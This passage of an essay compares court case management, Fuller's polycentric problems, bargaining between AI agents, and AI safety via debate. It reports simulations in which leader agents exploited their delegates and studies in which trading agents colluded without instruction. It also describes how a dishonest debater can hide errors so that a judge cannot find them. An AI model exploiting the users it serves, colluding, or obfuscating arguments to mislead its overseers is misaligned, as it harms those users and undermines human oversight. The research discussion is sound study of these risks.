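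Some evidence supported her point about speed. The Act also required the courts to publish how many old cases each judge had. *Just, Speedy, and Inexpensive?* (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, 2000), a later summary with the same title, reports that the number of cases pending for more than three years fell by about 25 per cent. Judges evidently cared about the figure. Engstrom and colleagues cite two studies of whether a related list of matters pending for over six months made judges' work worse. De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman concluded that it probably affected quality, while Petkun found mixed evidence.

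### A hundred and twenty-one thousand foreclosures

Resnik wrote about individual judges, mostly in federal courts. Engstrom and colleagues argue that American state courts have since come to do much of their work through a different kind of management, in which the court as an organisation manages cases in bulk. They call such courts "managerial courts".

Their opening example is Miami-Dade County in Florida. By 2009, as the mortgage crisis deepened, foreclosure filings there had risen to more than 121,000, from about 9,500 a few years earlier. Jennifer Bailey, the judge in charge of the civil division, concluded that her court could not "judge our way out". The court had about two dozen judges, so each would have had roughly 5,000 foreclosures. At ten minutes per case, each judge would have needed more than 800 hours for foreclosure hearings, in addition to the time for other kinds of cases.

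Bailey's court hired case managers, who read each file first and attached a top sheet that pointed out legal problems and gaps in the evidence. Judges and staff got a 53-page book of standard instructions and checklists. The court tracked its teams' performance and set up a mediation programme that could resolve a case without a judge. Later, a task force considered sending all of a bank's cases to one judge, who could then watch how the bank behaved.

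In a managerial court, the judge may know too little about a case, because staff have sorted the file and a checklist has narrowed the questions before she opens it. Engstrom and colleagues call this danger estrangement. It is almost the reverse of what worried Resnik, whose managing judge knew too much about the case and had too much freedom in handling it. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that litigants may find it hard to discover, let alone challenge, the internal rules that determine how much attention their case gets. They cite an estimate that the ordinary rules of civil procedure govern fewer than five per cent of civil cases in Arizona.

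Most foreclosures are legally separable, since whether a bank can prove its claim to one house does not depend on the house next door. They become interdependent when they wait for the same judge, because an hour she spends on one family's case is an hour she cannot give to another's. The court's calendar is therefore a polycentric problem. Courts solve it by managerial direction, as Fuller would have recommended, rather than by letting 121,000 households argue about who should go first, and they keep the hearing for deciding who is right. Engstrom and colleagues' account fits this division of labour well, though they do not put it in Fuller's terms.

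The division works only if the hearing is real. In consumer debt cases, more than 70 per cent of defendants never respond, and the plaintiff wins by default. California forbids its judges to enter a default judgment for a debt buyer unless the company has attached certain documents. Judges often fail to check for them, and have entered thousands of judgments in error. Deciding cases individually isn't reliably better when the law requires more of the person deciding. Among the officials who decide American disability claims, approval rates within a single office have ranged from 9 to 95 per cent.

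For such cases, Engstrom and colleagues think that management can protect people better than a right to be heard that they never use. Software that checked every debt claim for missing documents would help even defendants who did not come to court. But Engstrom and colleagues still want judges to keep what they call an adjudication core. A litigant must be able to argue that the standard treatment does not suit her case, the judge must remain neutral, and a judge rather than the staff must be responsible for any decision that calls for discretion.

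They put most weight on quality control, because appeals are a poor way to find out how well a court is doing. People who appeal are not a representative sample, and some faults, such as a judge's bias, may not be visible in any single case. An agency can instead audit a sample of its decisions, or have its judges review each other's work. The risk is that judges will try to improve their ratings at the expense of their decisions. For example, a judge rated by the number of cases she closes may close them too fast. Publishing the ratings before an election would also give court managers leverage over judges who are supposed to be independent.

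### When the manager is an AI agent

These writers discussed courts, so applying their ideas to agents is an inference. The school's agent resembles Resnik's judge in that it has a lot of information about the people involved and controls the whole matter. It also resembles the court in Miami, because it handles requests in bulk and may never examine any one of them closely.

Detachment is the least practical protection to keep, because an agent that did not know who played in the orchestra would be impartial but useless. The school can, however, stop the agent from judging complaints about its own work. The family court in Kansas City has a similar separation. According to Engstrom and colleagues, an automated questionnaire there sorts cases into procedural tracks, and the judge learns only which track a case is on, so the answers cannot influence her view of who should win. The drawback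 is that families have to reduce their circumstances to simple yes-or-no answers.

Whoever checks a disputed fact, such as whether the cellist has a medical exemption, should see the school's records but not the agent's estimate of how many classes would have to move if she were right. That estimate is relevant to deciding how to correct a mistake, but not to whether there was one.

Reasons and records should be easier to preserve than they were in a judge's office, because the agent can log each change it makes, the data it used and the alternatives it rejected with little effort. A reviewer can use the log to answer Molot's question of whether anyone could have argued with the decision, and on what basis. If the agent moved biology because of a written rule about laboratory safety, a teacher can dispute its reading of the rule. But if it picked one of a thousand equally good timetables,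 there may be nothing to dispute except the timetable as a whole.

Appeals against an agent's decisions will probably protect people less well than appeals in court. Most of the sixty students whose week the agent rearranged will not know that a request from the chemistry teacher caused the change, and each has lost too little to bother complaining. Audits can make up for some of this. Every month, someone could pick fifty of the agent's changes at random and trace how they affected people, whether or not anybody had objected.

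The auditor would need a standard to check against, though. California's rule on debt claims is easy to check because the documents are either there or not. A school can likewise count missed lunches and double-booked rooms. But a timetable could pass every such test and still be much worse than another that the agent never considered. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare complete timetables, perhaps by having a second system produce an alternative from the same data.

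The choice of targets matters at least as much as the audit. A school that rates its agent by how many requests it grants, or how fast, gives it the same incentive to favor speed that Resnik saw in judges, and the burden will fall on students who made no request. The school could start by counting the changes that the agent imposes on other people.

Requiring a person to approve each plan does not ensure that anyone answers for the result, because a head teacher can sign a forty-page timetable after glancing at it for a minute. Engstrom and colleagues describe the same problem in eviction cases, where a judge may rubber-stamp a settlement that somebody else arranged. New York responded by requiring the judge to go through nine set topics with any tenant who has no lawyer before accepting the settlement. A school could similarly require the head teacher to find out, before signing, which students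 had lost most under the new timetable and whether anyone had spoken to them.

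## The case for bargaining and dispersed authority

Fuller's alternative to managerial direction was contract, or reciprocity, which deals with a polycentric problem roughly the way a factory and its supplier settle a delivery date. A head teacher can ask which students lost most under a new timetable because she can change the whole timetable. A factory's buying agent has no such authority over its supplier. If it needs parts a week sooner, it can only offer to pay more, and the supplier can then offer another customer a discount for waiting. Nobody in the chain has to know the whole delivery schedule.

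### Why a trade needs no verdict

According to Fuller, the two museums agreed on a division of Mrs Timken's paintings that was meant to meet both their needs as fully as possible and be fair in money terms. The two-picture version of the problem shows how bargaining can do this. Suppose a judge has mistakenly given both the Renoir and the Cézanne to the Gallery. The Gallery values the pair at 12 and the Renoir alone at 10, so it would lose only 2 by giving up the Cézanne. The Metropolitan would gain 7, so any price between 2 and 7 leaves both museums better off. By trading, they reach the best division without explaining their tastes to anyone.

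Fuller expected a judge with this job to be tempted to use an old rule for brothers who inherit an estate, in which one brother divides the estate into two shares and the other picks. If the Metropolitan divides, it will put one picture in each share, because otherwise the Gallery could take both. The Gallery then picks the Renoir. The judge gets the same result as before without needing to know anything about French painting.

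A judge owes the losing side reasons because she imposes the result on it. Fuller's farmer, who trades potatoes for onions, does not have to defend the trade on general grounds, because the other farmer could have refused. Consent partly replaces the reasons a judge would have to give. This is useful in a polycentric problem, where there may be good reasons for the whole arrangement but none for any one part of it. However, consent justifies a deal only to the people who agreed to it.

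Bargains may also be easier to contain than rulings. In the 1962 paper, Fuller reports Jesse Freiden's 1947 observation that when a tribunal set a wage, the award tended to spread to workplaces where it did not fit, because people took it as a statement of what was right. A negotiated wage could stay where the parties had negotiated it. Similarly, an AI agent that lets one customer pay late has not set a rule about late payment.

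Fuller thought only some questions were fit for a deal. He considered a union in which 51 per cent of the members slightly prefer one arrangement and 49 per cent strongly prefer another. A vote would satisfy the 51 per cent, while a deal might make everyone better off. He saw much merit in such deals where the issue was "essentially separable from the welfare of the group as a functioning whole". Two footballers could swap lockers under this test, but not positions, because that would affect how the other nine play.

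This limit weakens the case for contract as a general solution to polycentric problems, whose effects do not stay separate. The Timken bargain worked because everyone with a claim to the pictures was a party to it. Most of the argument about bargaining by AI agents is over whether they could include everyone with a claim when the group is much larger.

### An agent for every resident

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their differences privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because they have to find each other, agree on terms and make sure both sides keep them. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that advanced AI could make these costs very small by giving each person an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. Krier leads a policy team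 at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

In one of the essay's examples, a resident has a child with asthma, so the resident's agent asks a high fee from any diesel truck that would use the street. The truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents drop their fees at once. A ban on traffic would treat the two journeys alike. Krier follows Friedrich Hayek in arguing that a central planner cannot know enough about local circumstances to write a better rule.

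Krier offers this as a solution to externalities, the costs that people's actions impose on others, but it also seems to suit Fuller's problem. If the fee sends trucks down the next street, the residents there can raise their own fee, and the trucks will adjust again. A court that set the price of aluminium would have to trace its effects on thirty kinds of steel, whereas in a market a manufacturer who finds aluminium too expensive buys steel, and the steelmakers respond when their orders rise.

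Bargaining is harder when a deal needs many people's agreement. Suppose a developer wants to put up an ugly building and has to buy the consent of every homeowner nearby. One of them may hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment he would accept. Software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price if the developer agrees. Krier argues that members would do best to be honest, because exaggerating could make the deal fail without raising their payment.

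That is right for most members, but probably not for all. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000, and the developer would pay up to $200,000 in total. If the common price has to satisfy all three, it is $50,000 each. The third homeowner can claim to need $60,000 and will get it, because his figure sets the price. Krier's further safeguard, a tax on whatever value people claim, would make such exaggeration expensive. But somebody would have to choose the tax rate, and the homeowners are unlikely to agree on it by bargaining.

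Krier would leave some matters outside bargaining. Courts would still enforce the agents' contracts, and the law would forbid some actions, such as releasing a pathogen, no matter how much anyone offered to pay. Communities would decide questions about their basic values through a process that gave each person's agent equal weight, however rich its user. Krier also says we would not want everyone's agents micromanaging monetary policy, so someone else would still have to set the interest rate.

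### Many rules instead of one

Krier also co-wrote *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) with five others, and most of the six are at Google DeepMind. The paper pictures society as a patchwork quilt. Leibo and colleagues doubt that rational people would ever agree on one ethics, even with enough time and information. They find the opposite assumption in much alignment research. If it were true, developers could try to work out that ethics and build it into AI. Leibo and colleagues also worry that an AI system built around a single answer would end up coercing people who reject it.

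They would rather ask how people who go on disagreeing can live together. They propose four principles for AI systems:

- Contextual grounding means that a system should know where it is and whom it is dealing with. A mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from an assistant that helps write comedy but not from one that provides technical support.
- Community customization lets different communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
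- Continual adaptation requires a system to keep learning from people's approval and disapproval after its release.
- Polycentric governance divides decisions about AI behaviour among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each with a defined role. The word here has the Ostroms' sense, so it describes who holds authority.

These could all apply to systems built on the same underlying model. Its provider would keep basic safety limits in place, and developers who build on the model would adapt the rest.

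Leibo and colleagues call this a shift from "moral unification" to "conflict management", so their proposal keeps some of the language of disputes. It also keeps courts as a practical way, alongside legislatures and habits of compromise, to let people live together without agreeing. People may accept a judge's ruling against them because they accept the process. The proposal gives up the idea that one judge's view of the right values, or one written constitution, should govern every AI system.

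This handles disagreements about values well, but it is a less complete answer when people need the same room. A school could let the science department and the orchestra each customize its own agent, and both agents might still want Tuesday morning. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that one group's norms often affect others, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and they leave such clashes to negotiation, courts and legislatures. Nearly everything in a timetable is a clash of this kind, so the shared institutions would have to settle most of it.

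Leibo and colleagues also think it may be more productive to stop any one person, company or AI system from becoming dominant than to perfect each agent's motives. That depends on authority staying dispersed and on the people who hold it having a reason to behave.

### Thirty agents and their leaders

*The Delegation Dilemma* examines both conditions with a mathematical model and simulations. In the model, each agent either works alone or joins a group and lets its leader, called the centre, make decisions. Groups save money because they share a fixed cost. But a centre can exploit its members, called delegates. Their main defence is to leave.

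With the numbers used in the simulations, an agent that works alone loses 1 in every round. In a group of m agents, each member loses 1/m, and a delegate loses another 0.6 by giving up control. A delegate would therefore lose 1.1 a round in a pair, which is worse than working alone, and about 0.93 in a group of three. So a group needs at least three members to be worth joining for a delegate.

The upper limit comes from the centre's incentives. The centre gains 0.4 a round by exploiting a delegate, who can leave after five rounds. In a group of m, the departure raises the centre's share of the cost from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), which is a large increase in a group of three but a small one in a big group. The game has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so the exploitation is worth about 1.96 to the centre. If nobody replaces the delegate, the centre's expected loss is about 2.26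 in a group of seven and 1.70 in a group of eight. The centre therefore comes out ahead by exploiting a delegate once the group reaches eight.

Thirty agents must form between five and ten groups if each agent is to belong to a group that is worth joining and whose centre has reason to behave. This is an argument for polycentric governance, because a single large group would save the most money, but its centre would lose little if any one agent left.

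The simulations tested whether agents running on the language model GPT-6 Luna would organise themselves this way. The researchers ran five matched pairs of simulations. In each pair, one simulation began with a single centre in charge of all thirty agents, and the other began with every agent alone. Each simulation lasted twenty periods of five rounds. Exploited delegates always found out and had to leave at the end of the period, though they might later get a chance to rejoin. The researchers counted a period as polycentric if it had at least two groups with three to seven members each.

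| | Began under one centre | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric periods | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' rounds spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of delegates' rounds under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

All ten simulations became polycentric at some point, but none stayed stable. Groups grew past the limit, sometimes to fourteen members, then lost the delegates their centres had exploited and formed again. The centres took nearly all the benefit, even though delegates had several centres to choose from. A share above 100 per cent means that the delegates as a group would have done better alone.

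One reason is that lost delegates could return or others could replace them, which weakens the threat of leaving. The researchers also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 of the decisions about exploitation that Luna had faced. Sol began exploiting someone new in 41.8 per cent of them, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. Where only Sol did so, it mostly stressed in its written explanations that new or returning members would replace those who left, while Luna stressed the higher costs to come. These explanations may not reveal what caused the choices, but Sol's expectation was reasonable given the rules.

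The percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would cheat their users in real life, because the game offered exploitation as a profitable option and used only five independent sets of random draws. The more important finding is that a model's willingness to lead did little to predict how it would treat its delegates, since Luna and Sol both volunteered to be centres more than 96 per cent of the time. The paper also warns that centres running on the same model might make the same mistakes, in which case dividing authority among them would protect people less than it appears to.

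### Agents in the marketplace

Agents can already complete ordinary bargains with real goods. In another experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week trading on behalf of employees at the company's San Francisco office, in a marketplace like Craigslist. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

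Agents do not all bargain equally well. In a market where some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item and the Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These sums are not trivial, since the average deal was worth a little over $21. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that people with weaker agents could lose significant amounts of money to people with stronger ones.

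Krier expects competition to deal with bad agents, because users will leave them for better ones. But VPN Central reports that the people in Anthropic's experiment did not clearly notice when a weaker model put them at a disadvantage. Someone who is content with a price has little reason to change agents, even if a better one would have saved them two dollars on every purchase.

Bargaining makes both sides better off only if each would walk away from a bad deal. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that AI agents would. It compares simulated markets of LLM agents, in which expert sellers know more than consumers, with earlier human experiments by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. About 50 to 60 per cent of human sellers took part, while participation among the agents was often close to 100 per cent, though their trade was much more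 concentrated. In some versions, consumer agents kept approaching sellers even though doing so earned them less on average than staying out. Seller agents instructed to care about efficiency often traded at a loss.

### People outside the deal

Even two excellent negotiators can reach a deal that harms someone else. A factory may get its parts early because the supplier quietly moves another customer to the back of the queue. Tests of bargaining skill can easily miss this. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, describes 2,160 supply-chain negotiations by nine models, with differences in whether demand is high or low, who makes the first offer and how patient the two sides are. It compares the results with a theoretical benchmark for when the parties agree, what form of contract they choose and how they divide the gains, none of which would reveal a late delivery to a third company.

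Krier replies by proposing to bring the third party into the bargain. If a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price. This would remove much of the advantage that one large company has over many people who each lose a little.

Bargaining works best if the residents have a right to clean air, because then the factory has to buy their consent. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop. Krier accepts that bargaining cannot decide who starts with which right, and leaves that question to existing law and democratic politics. At the school, a student with a guaranteed lunch hour could sell it or keep it. Without that guarantee, the cellist might have to pay the chemistry teacher to keep her lunch hour.

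Wealth also affects the bargains people make. In Krier's example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the money now. The agreement is voluntary but may not put the land to its best use. Krier suggests publicly funded agents for people who cannot afford one, much like public defenders, and perhaps an equal allowance of computing credits for everyone. A school could go further by giving all its students the same number of points to spend on their timetables. Students would then have equal budgets, but their agents could still differ in quality unless the school supplied those too.

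Publicly funded agents would also help people who would otherwise have none. But next year's students cannot instruct an agent this year, and the supplier's other customers may not know there is anything to bargain about.

Some deals depend on leaving people out. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which trading agents divided up markets or competed less without any instruction to collude. Each agent served its owner faithfully, and checking the agents one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The paper proposes a public "governance graph" that specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence. Agents would then collude less because they would no longer gain from it.

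The monitors in such a system would sometimes be wrong, and agents would break agreements, so dispersed bargaining still needs a way to settle disputes. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes decentralized bodies to decide them at machine speed. It would also give each agent a permanent, non-transferable identity, so that an agent with a bad record could not start again under another name and keep its money and skills. The paper opens with a passage from Fuller, who writes that "no single concentration of intelligence, insight, and good will" can secure the rule of law. The passage is about interpreting statutes, not polycentric tasks, but it supports the paper's view that several institutions have to share the work.

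### When separate deals do not add up

Suppose Ms Adams teaches on Monday and wants Tuesday, Mr Brown teaches on Tuesday and wants Wednesday, and Mrs Clark teaches on Wednesday and wants Monday. No two of them can make a swap that suits both. If Adams and Brown exchange days, Adams gets the day she wants, but Brown gains nothing by moving to Monday. All three would get what they want if they rotated together, but agents that looked only for two-way trades would never find the rotation.

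A similar difficulty arises when things are useful only in combination. To move a chemistry class, its agent needs a laboratory, a technician and two dozen students who are all free at the same hour. If it bargains for them separately, it may pay for the laboratory and then find that the technician is busy. It could make each deal conditional on the others, but then every agent involved has to wait for the rest, and the negotiation begins to resemble drawing up a whole timetable.

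*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) makes the general point that agents who can talk and negotiate freely will not necessarily reach a stable or efficient result. A result is stable if no two participants would both rather leave their partners for each other. Economists have designed matching mechanisms to produce such results. Participants typically rank their options, and a fixed procedure determines who gets what. The paper examines whether these mechanisms keep their theoretical properties when language models make the choices.

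A matching mechanism would easily find the three teachers' rotation if it could process all their preferences together. It combines features of Fuller's two remedies, since the people affected state what they want, as in a negotiation, but a central procedure makes the assignments. Whoever designs the procedure has some of a manager's power. A rule that gives priority to senior teachers, for instance, may affect the outcome more than anything the agents say.

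Fuller's remark about separable matters suggests that a school could let teachers' agents trade playground duties freely, because a swap doesn't affect anyone else's schedule. A trade that moved a class would go to whoever was responsible for the whole timetable, even if both teachers wanted it.

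## Can a decision with many effects be split into two-sided disputes?

Swapping playground duties is a separable task, so a school can leave it to the teachers concerned. In *The Logic of Liberty*, Polanyi gives the example of a group of women shelling peas, whose total achievement "is simply the sum of their individual outputs". The same is true of a chess team whose score is the number of games its members win.

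Most decisions are less tidy. To see how far a decision is from pea-shelling, we can write the value of the whole as the value of each part plus corrections for the parts' effects on each other. For three possible changes:

V = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + w₁₂ + w₁₃ + w₂₃ + w₁₂₃

Here v₁ is what change 1 is worth by itself, w₁₂ is the extra gain or loss from making changes 1 and 2 together, and w₁₂₃ is any further effect that appears only when all three changes are made. A term counts only if every change in its subscript is made. The decision is separable if all the w terms are zero.

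Splitting a decision is safe if the w terms are small compared with the v terms. A judge can rule on a change alone if its own gain or loss is bigger than the sum of the absolute values of all the w terms that include it, because then nothing that happens to the other changes can affect whether it is good or bad. Even when a change fails this test, separate rulings may do little harm. If the w terms add up to between -1 and 1 in every plan, separate rulings produce a plan at most 2 below the best one.

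### Three surgery lists and too few beds

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule its operating theatres. Three surgeons each ask it to move a day's operations to Friday, and a colleague objects to each request. The surgeon would gain 5 from the move and the colleague would lose 3, so each move has a net benefit of 2 for the two of them. But patients need recovery beds after their operations, and every pair of moves leaves those patients worse off by 3.

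| Lists moved | Surgeons' gains | Colleagues' losses | Patients' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 9 | −3 |

If the agent hears each request separately, with only the surgeon and the colleague taking part, all three surgeons win. Each ruling is right about the two people involved, but together the rulings leave the hospital worse off than if the agent had refused all three requests.

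An agent that could see the beds would grant the first request and stop, because a second move would gain 2 and lose 3. That gives the best possible total. But the surgeon who filed at 9:00 gets Friday and the one who filed at 9:05 does not, although their claims are equal. This is similar to the queue jumping in the title of Roach's article. Drawing lots would be fairer, but it would require the hospital to treat the requests as one decision.

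If the claims are unequal, filing order can also lower the total value. Suppose the last surgeon's move were worth 4 instead of 2. The agent would grant the first request, refuse the second and grant the last, for a total of 3. Granting only the last would have given 4.

The patients' absence from the hearings explains only part of the problem. Someone speaking for them at the second hearing could have shown that moving another list would leave them 3 worse off. But if three judges heard the requests at the same time, that person would have nothing to object to at any hearing, because no list would have moved yet. Each judge also has to know what the others are deciding.

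How much this matters depends on the numbers. If each pair of lists caused patients a loss of only half a point, each move's own value of 2 would outweigh the most it could add in bed-related losses, which is 1. Granting all three requests would then be right, and separate hearings would do no harm.

When the effects of changes depend on each other, judging each change separately can miss a gain as well as a loss. Suppose the hospital could open its discharge lounge on Saturdays, move a pharmacist's shift to Saturday, or do both. Either change alone wastes money and is worth −1. Both together let patients collect their medicines and go home a day sooner, and are worth +3. Ruling on each change separately would mean rejecting both and losing that gain.

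Telling the judge about earlier rulings does not help this time, because moving the pharmacist is still worth −1 with the lounge closed. Someone has to propose the two changes together, and in a two-sided hearing probably nobody will, since each manager has a losing case. Courts can join related claims, but someone must first notice that they are related, and sixty possible changes contain 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three to check.

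### Polanyi's frame of rods

Polanyi thought that many polycentric problems could be solved by a series of small adjustments. Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020) describes his example, a frame of straight rods fastened together at their ends. Someone nails the top of the frame to a support and hangs a weight from the frame. The load on each rod depends, directly or indirectly, on all the others. Calculating the frame's new shape is therefore very complicated, but the frame settles into that shape as each part responds to the parts around it.

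Polanyi recommended a similar method for problems too hard to calculate exactly, which is to adjust one centre at a time while holding the others fixed. Suppose a surgical ward needs ten nurses, less half the number on the recovery ward, and the recovery ward needs eight, less half the number on the surgical ward. If the recovery ward starts with no nurses, the surgical ward needs 10. Recovery then needs 3, so the surgical ward needs 8.5, recovery 3.75, and the surgical ward 8.125. The numbers approach 8 and 4, and each round removes three-quarters of the remaining error. The same method works for Henderson's fuel tank, where size and mileage depend on each other.

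This seems to show that a polycentric decision can be split, since every step is a narrow question. Reviewing the lists one at a time also corrects the mistake over the surgery lists. With all three lists on Friday, the agent reviews the first and finds that moving it back would save patients 6 and give up only 2. Moving the second back would then save 3 and again give up 2. Only the third list stays on Friday, which gives the hospital its best total.

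But two surgeons have now lost rulings they had already won. Courts normally treat a judgment as final. An arrangement that can reopen any ruling whenever another changes is much closer to what Fuller called managerial direction. The order of review also determines which surgeon keeps Friday, just as the order of filing did before.

Polanyi's method can also stop too soon. Moving the pharmacist makes things worse while the lounge is closed, and opening the lounge makes things worse while the pharmacist works weekdays. An agent that considered one change at a time would make neither and miss the +3 from making both. In a comment on the Club Troppo essay, Paul Frijters asks in what sense the frame's response is efficient, since social systems react "but not always for the better". The missed +3 supports his point. He also points out that armies and space programmes break enormous problems into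 pieces, so the advantages of dividing up work are not unique to markets.

More computing power helps a good deal. With twenty possible changes, a computer can compare the million or so combinations almost at once and find any package among them. With sixty, there are more than a quintillion combinations, and checking them all at a billion a second would take over 36 years. Good search methods can often skip most of them, though. Some problems that were beyond exact calculation when Polanyi wrote in 1951 are now routine.

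His case against central planning rested on more than arithmetic. As Aligica and Tarko explain it, a planner cannot guess people's preferences from outside, because people reveal them only through what they do, and no central office could gather all the information that production requires. Faster computers help more with gathering information than with learning preferences. The hospital's agent cannot assign a value to the lounge and the pharmacist together until somebody mentions that patients are waiting on the ward for their medicines, and the nurse who knows this may not realize that it matters to a scheduling system.

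### Splitting the argument instead of the decision

Another approach is to leave the plan whole and divide up the argument about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed something like this for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. In a zero-sum contest, two systems state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that lying in such a contest is harder than refuting a lie.

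"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, leaving out considerations such as the beaches and the weather, and ends at a fact the judge can check. She doesn't need to see the rest of the tree, provided each debater would have used a better reply if there had been one.

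Irving and colleagues tried a very simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing one pixel to the judge, a program that could not see the rest of the picture. With six pixels revealed this way, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent with six pixels chosen at random.

Some questions are especially easy to narrow. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, then gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range in this way. After about twenty rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

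This works because the total is a sum, as in the pea example. Irving and colleagues say that debate can combine pieces of evidence perfectly when a simple operation such as addition is enough, but they are unsure about other cases. The value of a complete hospital plan is also a sum once the bed costs have their own entries. For all three lists, it is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. If Alice claims that the plan is worth +6, Bob can point to a missing bed cost, and the judge can count the beds. If Alice's total is right, Bob can still win by producing a better plan.

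So the hospital may have to choose a plan as a whole, but a judge can check it in pieces. Irving and colleagues do not discuss polycentric decisions, so this application of their idea is an inference. It works only if the debate is about the whole plan. They note that a system that acts in the world needs one debate per action, because it can work out each action only after taking the previous one. If the hospital held a debate on each request and told the judge to ignore the others, it would in effect be holding three separate hearings.

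### What the theory guarantees

The best-known result about debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with limited time who works alone can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system gives her an answer with supporting evidence, she can also answer questions whose answers are easy to check. Adding a second system that can reply lets her answer harder questions, because the first system now needs an answer to which the second has no good response. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of rounds can grow in step with the size of the question, the judge can solve every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One example is finding perfect play in a game of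 Go with a limit on turns.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and that the judge is a program that applies its test without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real people and systems.

Under the same generous assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the two values that went into it. For a calculation of about a million steps, she reads 23 bits: 20 to find the step and 3 to check it. This works only if Bob can find the mistake.

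### Arguments too tangled to check

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side knows how to locate.

They illustrate this with a very large number of the kind used in encryption. The honest debater can show by a reliable test that the number has prime factors. The dishonest one replies that it has none smaller than X and none larger than X, and therefore none. One of the first two claims must be false. To keep identifying the false claim as the argument narrows, the honest debater would have to find the factors, and the encryption depends on that being impractical. He can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge cannot tell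 the two situations apart.

Judges might learn to recognise that particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments, with no obvious sign of dishonesty, for all the physics questions they had been studying.

They also ran into a problem similar to the hospital's, which they call dependent answers. An honest debater may know that claims A and B cannot both be true but not know which is false. Giving each a 50 per cent chance does not express that they conflict. They solved this by having the debater answer the later question assuming the earlier answer was right, so A has a 50 per cent chance and B, given A, has none. Splitting an argument into pieces is therefore safe only if the debaters carry information from one piece to the next.

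Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it fail. Theoretical work from the past two years develops the idea of robustness. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she has hidden an error so well that she cannot find it herself, she cannot reliably show where Bob's estimates are wrong.

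The drawback is that Alice can also lose with a correct argument if its conclusion is too sensitive to each of its parts. The first version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If it isn't, he picks one of its parts at random, using calculated odds, and they debate that part next. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it:

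- Alice says that 66 of them do. If most in fact do not, at least 17 of her 66 statements are false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking just one.
- Alice says that 50 of them do. A single false statement would now be enough to reverse the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him object to the argument as too fragile, and Alice loses.

Each paper's support may itself depend on another argument of the same kind. With three such levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and about 190 debates would expose it with 95 per cent probability. Checking everything would require nearly a million separate judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no other procedure that learns what the judge thinks only by asking her questions can do substantially better.

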